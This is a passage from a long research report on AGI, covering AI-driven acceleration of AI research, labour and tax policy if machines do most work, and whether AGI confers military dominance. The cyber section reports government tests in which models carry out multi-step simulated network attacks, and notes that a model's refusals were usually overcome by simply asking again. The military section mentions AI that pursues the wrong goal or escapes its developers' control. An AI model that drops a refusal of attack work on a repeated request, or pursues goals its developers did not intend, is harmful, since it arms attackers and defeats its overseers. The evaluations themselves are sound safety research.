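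The actual figure appears to be lower. Between early 2025 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Engineers at the company reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. This puts the product of the three quantities a little below 0.6. For the product to reach 1 over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, and they think the reported fourfold gain is very probably too high.

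This is reassuring about the recent past, but less so about the next few years. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest point was probably worth more than the first. The threshold is also uncertain. It would fall to about 11% if the return to research effort were 1.4, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, although the two papers measure effort slightly differently. Because both figures are so uncertain, they don't rule out the feedback becoming self-sustaining soon.

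Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will speed up its own development. In METR's pilot survey of August 2025, the median expert forecast was a 20% chance that the combined growth of AI computing power and efficiency would become three times as fast by 2029. The median among superforecasters was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since AI could take over AI researchers' work without greatly speeding it up.

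An acceleration might also be confined to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider it more likely, at least in the near term, in programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Breakthroughs could come in those fields while progress in hospitals and government offices stays slow, and GDP might hardly change. They also warn that some limits on acceleration are political. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

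### Evidence from AI companies and the wider economy

The strongest signs of transformation come from AI companies. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Its lines of code per engineer per day increased roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

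These figures show how much work AI does, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic came closer to testing judgement by comparing Claude's choice of the next step in a research project with a human researcher's. Claude models made the better choice in half of the comparisons in 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days.

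Workers' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity are unreliable. In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in software they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the result is weak evidence about today's models, but it is still a reason to distrust surveys. Technical workers told METR in 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, far less than the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic, and neither group had work done without AI to compare against.

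Outside the technology industry, the effects are still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. If both expectations are right, firms will need slightly fewer workers. Executives may not know exactly what AI has changed, but if the economy's growth rate were about to double, most of them should already notice a difference.

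Young workers may be an exception. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records from the US company ADP. They found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall in the same way. Employers may be using AI for the simple tasks they once gave to beginners. The study can't rule out every other cause, such as the end of the hiring boom in technology, and a decline for one age group is much less than a general collapse in demand for labour.

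The task model explains why both could be true. When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, the person who does the rest can become more valuable. Hinton advised in 2016 against training more radiologists, but Jones points out that there are now more of them and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since AI may take over all their tasks. A beginner whose job is mostly routine tasks is in a position closer to the driver's.

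GDP can also miss part of AI's benefit, because people who use a free chatbot may gain far more from it than its maker earns. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that longer, healthier lives could matter more than AI's effect on growth. Flat GDP is therefore weak evidence that AI has changed nothing, though it is better evidence about future tax revenue.

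### Measurements that could tell transformation from ordinary growth

Several measurements would show which model is right sooner than growth statistics would:

| Measurement | Points to ordinary growth | Points to transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Research productivity gained per point of AI capability | Stays well below 15% | Rises past 15% and keeps rising |
| Efficiency of algorithms when computing power stops growing | Improves more slowly | Improves faster than threefold a year |
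| AI companies' research budgets | More AI researchers add little without more staff or experiments | AI researchers replace staff, and progress speeds up |
| Where firms' output rises | Mainly in programming and other work that is easy to check | In hospitals, construction and public offices too |
| Human tasks in automated jobs | People move to tasks that AI still can't do | AI soon learns those tasks as well |

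For the first of these, Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial in which a company gives some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compares their results after several months. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve little, adding millions of AI systems as researchers may also achieve little.

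The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, is a less reliable signal. In Jones and Tonetti's model, it falls to zero if machines eventually do everything. But if human tasks dwindle without ever disappearing, it stays roughly constant while growth accelerates, so a steady labour share doesn't rule out accelerating growth. A sustained fall would matter more for how governments raise money and support people's incomes.

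The earliest signs would appear inside AI companies, months or years before statistics offices could detect them. No company has published how it divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, which is one of the figures economists most need to estimate r.

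## How a government could keep incomes and tax revenue if machines did most work

Most governments tax wages more heavily than profits, and most households live on wages. If machines did most work, governments would lose tax revenue and households would lose income just as more people needed help.

Suppose a country has a national income of 100. Workers receive 60% of it and owners of capital 40%. The government takes 30% of labour income and 15% of capital income, so it collects 18 + 6 = 24. If the workers' share falls to 30% while total income stays the same, revenue falls to 9 + 10.5 = 19.5. Total income would then have to grow by about 23% to bring revenue back to 24.

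That would pay for existing spending but not for support for displaced workers. Wages have fallen by 30 points, so replacing only a fifth of the loss would take another 6 points of revenue. Income would have to grow by 54% to cover both. Without growth, the government could raise the same total revenue, 30 points, by taxing capital at 30%, the rate workers already pay, as long as the capital stayed in the country.

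### Whether growth would close the gap

In the example, the government collects 19.5% of national income instead of 24%, however large the economy becomes. Growth makes up for the lost share only if public spending grows more slowly than the economy. That is hard because nurses and teachers expect their pay to keep up with other people's, and richer voters tend to want better hospitals.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect for the European Union, where governments take 37% of labour income and about 20% of capital income in tax. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private firms and 2.5% in public services, and the economy grows by 12–14%. If public services grow in line with demand, deficits rise by 0.87% of output, almost entirely because capital income is taxed less than labour income. If services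 stay unchanged, deficits fall by 1.54% of output. The labour share falls by only about 4.5 points when services grow with demand. At the same tax rates, the 30-point fall in the example would reduce revenue by about 5% of output, not counting any spending on unemployment, which the model leaves out.

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, found a more hopeful result for the United States. In their most disruptive scenario, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster for 30 years, 6% fewer people work, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Federal debt still ends up 49% of GDP lower than it would otherwise have been. If well-paid workers shared in the extra income, the reduction would be 94% of GDP, because the government taxes labour more than capital.

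Most of this improvement comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. A retired American's pension, for example, rises with prices rather than with other people's incomes. In a milder scenario without job losses, this slower growth in spending accounts for 30 of the 39 percentage points by which debt falls. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has usually kept spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly stable as a share of GDP. A government could balance its books by letting services and benefits fall behind private incomes, but many people would have just lost their wages.

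### Keeping people in paid work

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 and over who lost jobs to foreign trade, but the programme lapsed for anyone laid off after June 2022. It covered half the difference in pay for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 would receive $10,000 a year, before any cap.

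The scheme raised employment and earnings in the short run. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites evidence that such insurance can pay for itself, because people claim less unemployment benefit and pay more income tax, but adds that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Congress could revive the scheme fairly quickly. Deciding who qualifies would be the hardest part, since officials can rarely prove that someone lost a job because of AI rather than a weak economy. Covering everyone who loses a job would avoid the need for proof but cost more.

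Retraining takes longer to set up and has a mixed record. According to Dynan and colleagues, the best results come from programmes that screen applicants, teach skills for industries with local vacancies, and help participants with practical problems. Some of these programmes have produced large and lasting gains in earnings. The United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and job services, relative to GDP, as the average advanced economy.

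Wage insurance and retraining work only if there are job vacancies. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find another job, and a retraining course is of little use if AI can do the new job by the time the student has learned it.

Governments could also try to influence which machines companies develop. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) examines how to favour innovations that increase demand for labour, including through robot taxes. A tax on machines that replace nurses, for instance, might lead a supplier to develop tools that help nurses instead. Steering sacrifices some output because firms give up cheaper methods. Its benefits are greater where the safety net is inefficient, and at first they increase as technology makes labour less valuable. Past a critical point they decline, and redistribution becomes the better policy. Steering therefore suits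 the early years of automation, and governments need to start well before they want results because companies take years to develop new products.

### Paying people who have no job

A universal basic income pays everyone a regular sum, whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues calculate that $15,000 a year for each American, slightly below the poverty line for a single person, would cost over $5 trillion a year. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. Using it to replace existing benefits would offset some of the cost, but would move money from people who are poor, old or disabled to people who are not.

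A cheaper option is to extend unemployment insurance. Benefits usually depend on previous pay, but Anthropic suggests gradually moving them toward the same amount for everyone if unemployment lasts for years. It is hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former cleaner once neither expects to work again.

Either policy could start within weeks if the government already had a reliable way to pay people. Many American states lacked one during the COVID-19 pandemic. They took months to apply emergency extensions to unemployment insurance and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

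Cash also doesn't replace the other things people get from work. In a survey of 12,000 Americans cited by Dynan and colleagues, 67% thought a world in which robots did almost every job would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how people should get an income in such a world, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a universal payment. Care for children and old people might suit a public jobs programme, because it needs little equipment and an ageing population will want more of it. In the 1930s, two American public jobs programmes each employed about 3 million people in a labour force of about 50 million.

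Researchers have studied smaller cash payments. In an American trial by Eva Vivalt and colleagues, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked slightly less than a comparison group. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time.

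These studies mainly test whether people stop working when they receive extra cash, a question that would matter much less if employers no longer needed workers. Most participants could still look for a job in an ordinary labour market, and the money came from donors or oil rather than taxes on their neighbours. The results can't show how people would cope with decades without paid work, what a payment large enough to live on would do to rents, or whether the owners of the machines would keep funding payments to people whose labour they didn't need.

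### Taxes on consumption, capital and AI

Higher taxes on labour could not fund such payments for long. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise from taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as labour's share of income does. They would rely mainly on consumption taxes, because owners of capital pay them when they spend their profits. According to the paper's Brookings page, Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and the company had no input into the paper.

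A consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor people, who save little, but a cash payment can reverse this. Suppose the government takes 20% of everything people spend and gives each person $10,000. Someone who spends $20,000 pays $4,000 in tax and ends up $6,000 better off, while someone who spends $200,000 pays $40,000 and ends up $30,000 worse off.

Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between AI that people use themselves and AI that firms use to produce other goods and services. If a household subscribes to an AI tutor, a tax on the subscription works like any other consumption tax. If an accountancy firm uses AI under a value-added tax, the firm reclaims the tax it paid on the AI, and its client pays tax on the final bill. A tax on the firm's chips would instead discourage investment that makes the economy more productive.

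| Tax | What the government taxes | How soon it could start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-added or sales tax | Household spending | Quickly where the tax exists; years elsewhere | Evasion; the rich can delay payment by saving |
| Token or digital-services tax | AI services sold to final users | Fairly quickly, through the same system | People can run open models on their own computers |
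| Compute or robot tax | Machines that firms use in production | Slowly, because officials must define the machines | Less investment |
| Higher tax on profits and capital gains | Income from all kinds of capital | In an ordinary budget | Capital and profits can move abroad |
| Tax on exceptional profits | Returns above what investors needed | Slowly, because the rules are complicated | Exceptional profit can look like a reward for risk |

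A tax on robots is hard to define, since spreadsheets have probably replaced more clerks than any physical robot has. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites scholars who doubt that governments could define, administer or justify one. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) prefer a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. Officials could measure tokens more easily than robots, but the tax would be the same on a token used to design a drug as on one used to write a birthday poem, unless the rate depended on price.

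A government can tax exceptional profits without necessarily reducing investment. If investors would have built a data centre for a return of 8% and it earns 30%, the government can take much of the other 22 points and the project is still worthwhile. In practice, officials can't observe the minimum return investors would have accepted. If only one AI start-up in ten succeeds, the winner's profit has to make up for nine failures, so a fair tax must also give relief for losses. A *windfall clause*, in which a company promises in advance to share very large profits, requires no legislation and costs the government nothing, but it's voluntary, and a company facing a huge bill would have a strong incentive to reinterpret it.

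Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant future in which autonomous AI systems use most of what they produce themselves, for example to build more AI. A tax on human consumption would then miss much of the economy. They propose taxing the systems' capital directly, though taking more now leaves less to grow and be taxed later. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. It rises to about 11% if the capital earns 20% a year and people are less willing to postpone consumption.

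Tax systems have changed this much before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the prospect of another such change with the introduction of modern income tax in the early twentieth century and the later rise of value-added tax. Both were responses to major economic shifts, and such responses sometimes came late.

### Owning part of the machines

A government that owns shares receives more when income moves from workers to owners. In the opening example, if a public fund held a tenth of the country's capital, its income would rise from 4 points to 7 as the labour share fell from 60% to 30%. The state's combined income from taxes and the fund would fall by about 2 points, instead of the 4.5 it would lose without the fund.

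If capital is worth two and a half years of national income, buying a tenth of it would cost 25 percent of a year's national income, which is more than the government's annual revenue. If the government borrowed the money, it would gain only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt. A fund that bought only listed shares might also miss much of the gain, because AI companies can grow enormously before they sell shares to the public. The government could instead take shares as tax. Dynan and colleagues describe one proposal under which companies that make generative AI would pay a one-time tax in shares, and another that would cover all firms, which avoids having to define an AI company.

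The best-known funds took decades to build. Norway made its first deposit in 1996, and its fund now holds more than $300,000 per inhabitant. If a fund pays out 3% a year, a basic income of $15,000 a year requires $500,000 per person. That is about $170 trillion for the whole United States, far more than all its listed companies are worth. Norway and Alaska also started with oil revenue that the state could claim as the oil was extracted, whereas AI profits belong to private companies.

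Supporters think ownership would survive a change of government better than a tax, because selling a stake is harder than cutting a rate. But a government can keep the stake and still cut the payments to citizens, as Alaska has done. Since 2016, its politicians have repeatedly paid smaller dividends from the state's fund than the traditional formula would give, and used the money for the state budget. Norway spends its fund's returns through the ordinary budget and pays no dividend.

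Individual accounts would make it harder for politicians to redirect the money. The US government has begun to open investment accounts for children, with a $1,000 deposit for those born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year above inflation, the deposit would grow to about $2,400 by the age of 18, which would be useful but wouldn't replace a wage. Anthropic wants to extend such accounts to working-age adults and fund them partly with shares in AI companies. Some owners will sell early or invest badly if they can sell freely, but accounts they can't sell from won't help someone who loses a job at 40. Anthropic would therefore allow withdrawals for retraining and relocation.

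### Mobile capital and countries without AI companies

The simplest way to repair the budget in the opening example was to tax capital at 30%, but companies can move capital abroad. For example, a company can register its software in a low-tax country and charge its own branches to use it. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but American corporate groups, including most of the leading AI companies, have since won an exemption from its main rules. Dynan and colleagues conclude that without international coordination, higher capital taxes would raise less money and harm growth more.

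Countries that buy AI from abroad would find it harder to keep their tax revenue. Suppose a call centre pays $10 million a year in wages, from which the government collects $3 million. The owner replaces the staff with a foreign AI service that costs $4 million a year, and keeps the remaining $6 million as profit. A 15% tax on that profit raises $0.9 million. The other $4 million goes abroad, along with any tax on the AI provider's profit.

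Bastani and colleagues found that foreign ownership can increase deficits even if governments keep public services the same. Foreign owners spend most of their income elsewhere, so they don't pay local consumption tax on that spending, and they may not pay local capital tax either.

A government can tax a foreign AI company at the point of sale because the customer is local. But if the tax exempts business use, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, a business such as a call centre pays no tax on the AI it uses, and the government has to collect from the people who buy the call centre's services. It can't do that if they live abroad. A country whose call centres serve foreign customers might accept the inefficiency of taxing business use, or buy foreign shares through a public fund, as Norway does. If it taxes foreign AI companies, it may also face retaliation. Canada dropped its digital-services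 tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

### AI companies' proposals and automatic triggers

Anthropic ties its proposals to the US unemployment rate, which Fortune (2026) put at 4.3% in June. At around 5%, the government would expand capital accounts, wage insurance and training. At around 10%, it would lengthen unemployment benefits, and Anthropic would also support rules to slow job displacement if they applied to every firm. If unemployment rose above historical peaks, the government might need a basic income, public wealth funds and new taxes, including levies on AI use. Anthropic says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that case, but is willing to pay its fair share. However, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that Amodei, its chief executive, thinks a basic income funded by "relevant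 companies" or a higher capital gains tax could be necessary.

OpenAI published its own proposals in April. According to The Decoder, they include a public wealth fund that pays citizens, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls them "intentionally early and exploratory". Both companies have an interest in the debate because they would pay many of these taxes and they benefit if voters believe that governments can manage the job losses. OpenAI also wants access to AI treated as a basic need like electricity, which would bring it customers. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but neither company has committed to a particular tax rate in them.

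Governments can pass some of these policies into law before they are needed. Dynan and colleagues suggest help for displaced workers that starts if unemployment stays above a set level, and government stock purchases that start if capital's share of income stays above a set level. Longer unemployment benefits, cash payments and a rise in an existing consumption tax also suit triggers like these, because the government can start them quickly and stop them later.

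The unemployment rate is a poor trigger by itself, because it doesn't count people who give up looking for work. In the scenario where 6% fewer people work, it rises by only two percentage points, which would take it from 4.3% to 6.3%, well short of Anthropic's 10%. Anthropic also advises governments to watch wages, labour force participation and the labour share.

A trigger would work poorly for share purchases, since investors would probably have bid up prices long before official figures showed a rise in capital's share of income. Dynan and colleagues think waiting is politically dangerous too, because the owners who gained most would be better able to block reform. They suggest starting a modest fund and a small programme for displaced workers now, and expanding them if necessary. Bourne (2026), in *Debatable*, a Semafor article republished by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that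 it is fruitless to debate an unaffordable new benefit for a jobs crisis nobody has seen. This is a strong objection to a full basic income today, but a weaker one to a law that costs almost nothing until the crisis comes.

### What governments have done so far

The Marshall Islands began a permanent national basic income in late 2025. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates, the scheme pays an average of $200 a quarter, and the International Monetary Fund has warned that the planned spending equals 8.1% of GDP. Officials describe the scheme as a buffer against automation in fisheries, but $800 a year is too little to replace a wage.

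Larger countries have mostly discussed the problem. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills introduced in the US Congress between March 2025 and March 2026 to assess or address AI's effects on jobs. A California bill from the 2023–24 session, listed by LegiPlex, stated an intent to create, through later legislation, a basic income for residents whose jobs AI replaces. Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, said in January 2026 that the country could consider a basic income for workers displaced by AI, but this was not government policy, according to eWeek's *Universal Basic Income Could Help Cushion UK Workers From AI Job Losses*.

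In June 2026 two American think tanks set up a bipartisan commission on AI and the workforce, led by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former House Speaker Paul Ryan. Broadband Breakfast's *Up to 50 Million Jobs Could Be Vulnerable to AI* (2026) reports that Raimondo rejected a basic income at the launch in favour of "dignified work".

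## Whether AGI would give one state military dominance

North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but neither China nor the United States could safely invade it, because it might respond with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in the volume by Kreps and colleagues to argue that wealth no longer gives a country the power to conquer a nuclear-armed state. If he is right, even explosive growth from AGI would not let one country rule the rest. By contrast, Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to surpass human cognitive ability within about a decade and cause an "immediate and total disruption" of strategy and war.

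A state has a *decisive advantage* if its lead is large enough for it to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed ones. This is a much higher standard than having the strongest armed forces. The United States has arguably had the strongest for decades, but it can't dictate terms to Russia or China.

### From a technical lead to dominance

For AGI to give one state a decisive advantage, four things would have to happen:

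1. The state gains a technical lead and keeps it long enough to use it.
2. AGI produces something with real military value.
3. The armed forces test it, build enough of it and learn to use it.
4. Rivals can't offset it by copying it, finding a countermeasure or threatening nuclear retaliation.

If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of happening, provided the earlier ones succeed, the chance of a decisive advantage is about 66%. At 70% for each step, it falls to 24%. Two analysts who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore reach very different conclusions.

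The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes a broader view of AGI and power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) names five mechanisms by which the United States or China could gain or lose power as AGI develops:

- *Economic growth and productive capacity.* A richer country can pay for more weapons and replace its losses faster.
- *Influence over the global information environment.* If people everywhere get their news and advice from one country's AI, that country can shape what they believe.
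- *New military capabilities.* These range from better cyberattacks to new weapons.
- *Large-scale misalignment or loss of control.* AI that doesn't do what its developers intended could damage the country that built it.
- *Downstream political effects.* Mass unemployment, for example, could divide a society or weaken its alliances.

Building AGI could leave a country weaker if it led to loss of control or political turmoil. CNAS also doubts that success would automatically bring dominance, because AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cost-effectively than other options. A system that designs a superb torpedo adds little if the navy mainly lacks dockyards. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which assumes that a lead can be temporary.

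### Cyber operations

Software needs no factory, so a lead in AI would probably affect cyber operations first. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a program, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of the tasks the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's previous estimate was eight months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

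AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second attack, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. But the researchers gave the models initial access, nobody defended the networks, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Newer models are more capable, but even GPT-6.2 Astra failed to break into a fully protected target in Irregular's tests.

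A break-in may also achieve little of strategic value. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper (Sulmeyer, 2026), explains that states have used cyber weapons almost entirely for tactical purposes because attackers struggle to predict the effects of an operation, secrecy rules complicate their work, and they have too few experts. Sulmeyer thinks AI will mainly relieve the shortage of experts and so make attacks with broad, lasting effects more feasible. A state with thousands of AI hackers could prepare attacks on every port and power company in an enemy country, but it would still struggle to predict how many would work or how quickly engineers would restore service.

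CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a war game in which an AI agent played China. The agent disrupted the contractors that supply the American military, then attacked the data that logistics software uses to forecast demand and route cargo. These attacks could cripple an operation that depends on speed, such as the defence of Taiwan, but they wouldn't remove America's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

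Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws before an enemy exploits them. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but didn't disable Ukrainian society. Fearon sees more danger if one state can repair the flaws in its own systems while shutting down its enemy's command networks. He doesn't know whether this is realistic, but thinks it could greatly help conventional forces, at least for a short time.

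### Intelligence and command

AGI could examine every satellite image and intercepted message a country collects, and propose battle plans faster than any human staff. But opponents can make themselves unpredictable. In Fearon's example, a general chooses between several lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, and no amount of intelligence would let an opponent predict the choice before the order goes out. Weisiger makes a similar point about Germany's conquest of France in 1940, when French and British generals could have encircled the German army if they had understood its plan sooner. AGI might have found the same plan, but the plan would still have been a gamble.

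AI can also help forces hide. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, RAND's Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions. They suggest that the US military use AI to support mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which a commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Units that work this way can keep fighting after an enemy cuts their communications.

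CNAS (2026) argued in March that as AI becomes more capable, trust becomes the main limit on using it for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber campaigns. An enemy may have tampered with the system, or the system may be pursuing the wrong goal. Officers who check every recommendation give up much of AI's speed, but if they check none, one hidden flaw could make them lose a battle.

### Drones and the factories behind them

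Autonomous drones could make numbers more important than quality. In Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the First World War, a force's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. A thousand simple drones would therefore beat 500 that are each three times as effective, because 1 × 1,000² is more than 3 × 500². Half of the simple drones would survive. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* reports that RAND's researchers used a model from the same period and found that a swarm of 950 cheap drones would defeat a force of better ones. The square law assumes that every drone can attack any enemy drone, so it fails if the enemy can jam a whole swarm at once.

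If the quantity of troops and weapons matters most, the country with the best AI may not have the strongest military. Scharre (2026) thinks cheap drones and AI are eroding American military dominance because they let smaller states and armed groups fight more effectively than their size would suggest. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so it could benefit even with slightly worse AI.

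Any advantage would also shrink with use. Both sides in Ukraine have answered new drones with jamming and simple netting. Weisiger expects advanced armies to destroy each other's equipment so quickly that resupply would limit even forces run by AGI. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting would help defenders more than attackers, who must expose themselves to cross open ground. He still thinks an early lead could let a state seize territory in some places. China, for example, might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would change the balance of power in Asia without giving China a decisive advantage.

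Much then depends on whether AGI makes weapons cheaper to produce. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks AGI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. He cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31–51% on production. If AI did everything except production for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would require production costs to fall by about 70–80% as well.

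Pimpale expects production to become cheaper too, since it includes a lot of office work and overpriced parts. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and testing, spread over few units. AI can reduce the cost of research, but manufacturers still have to test whether the finished device works under vibration, heat and cold.

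### What a six-month lead is worth

AGI would probably speed up weapons design more than testing and manufacture. The table shows a hypothetical weapons programme that takes ten years today.

| Stage | Today | Research ten times as fast | Testing and manufacture also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | 5 years | 6 months | 6 months |
| Testing | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Building factories and first units | 3 years | 3 years | 18 months |
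| Total | 10 years | 5.5 years | 3 years |

Simulations can replace some tests, but engineers need real flights to learn how a missile behaves and long trials to see how its parts wear out. Factories need machine tools, electricity and trained staff. Fearon adds that each new weapon requires thousands of decisions by people and organisations with conflicting goals, and better analysis doesn't remove those conflicts.

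Suppose one state is six months ahead in research, and testing and producing a finished design takes two years. At today's pace, the leader's design is only six months better than its rival's. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the same six-month lead is worth five years of progress at today's pace. The leader's design may be a generation ahead, but the first units still arrive two years after the design is finished. If the rival follows the same path, it fields an equal weapon six months after the leader does.

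The delay also gives the rival time to prepare. If its research speeds up tenfold when the leader starts production, it makes as much progress in the next two years as it would have made in 20 at its old pace. It started five years behind, so it finishes 15 years ahead of the design that the leader is then delivering. The rival can use that knowledge to develop countermeasures, although any that need new hardware must also be manufactured.

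Software weapons avoid most of this delay. The leader could update drones it already owns, or exploit a new vulnerability in an enemy's network, within days, so a five-year advantage would take effect almost immediately.

The United States had a much longer lead in nuclear weapons, with a four-year monopoly after 1945. Drexel (2026) points out in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that many of the people who built the bomb expected a lasting advantage. But the country had very few bombs for much of the monopoly, and it never managed to dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

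### How far behind the rivals are

The best measurements of AI leads show gaps of months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models that anyone can download with the best closed ones. In 2025, the open models performed like closed models released six to ten months earlier. By mid-2026, the gap was four to seven months. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that June, matched an Anthropic model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on a simulated network attack.

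A small state or criminal group could therefore obtain last winter's best hacking tools for very little money. A run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. When V4-Pro refused a task, the researchers usually just had to ask again.

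AISI measured only cyber skills, and the results don't show whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, still trailed the leading closed US models. Comparing release dates can also understate a lead, because a company may use its best model internally for months before selling it.

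Drexel thinks Chinese companies are following too closely for either country to achieve lasting dominance. This is a reasonable conclusion from progress so far, but it may not hold if AI research accelerates. If research moved ten times faster, a gap of four to seven months would equal three to six years of progress at today's pace. The gap in months could also grow, because the leader would have more chips to run AI researchers on. American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reposted by QOSHE. The essay nevertheless predicts that neither country will win outright. It argues that the United States could lead in advanced models while China leads in spreading cheaper ones and putting AI into machines and factories.

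### What a disarming strike would require

To dominate a nuclear-armed state, a country would have to destroy nearly all of that state's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of those launched. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says a state has a decisive strategic advantage when it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. By this standard, the United States would need the ability to disarm Russia as well as China.

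A strike meant to destroy every target must be extremely reliable against each one. Suppose the target state has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile missile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33% chance of destroying all 110. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99% chance against each. It would also have to hit almost all of them within minutes, and it could never rehearse the whole operation.

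Silos are the easiest nuclear launchers to find because they don't move, but an attacker must hit them almost directly and before their missiles are launched. Missiles fired from nearby submarines on a low path could travel 2,000 km in ten minutes, leaving the defender very little time to decide whether to launch.

#### Submarines and mobile launchers

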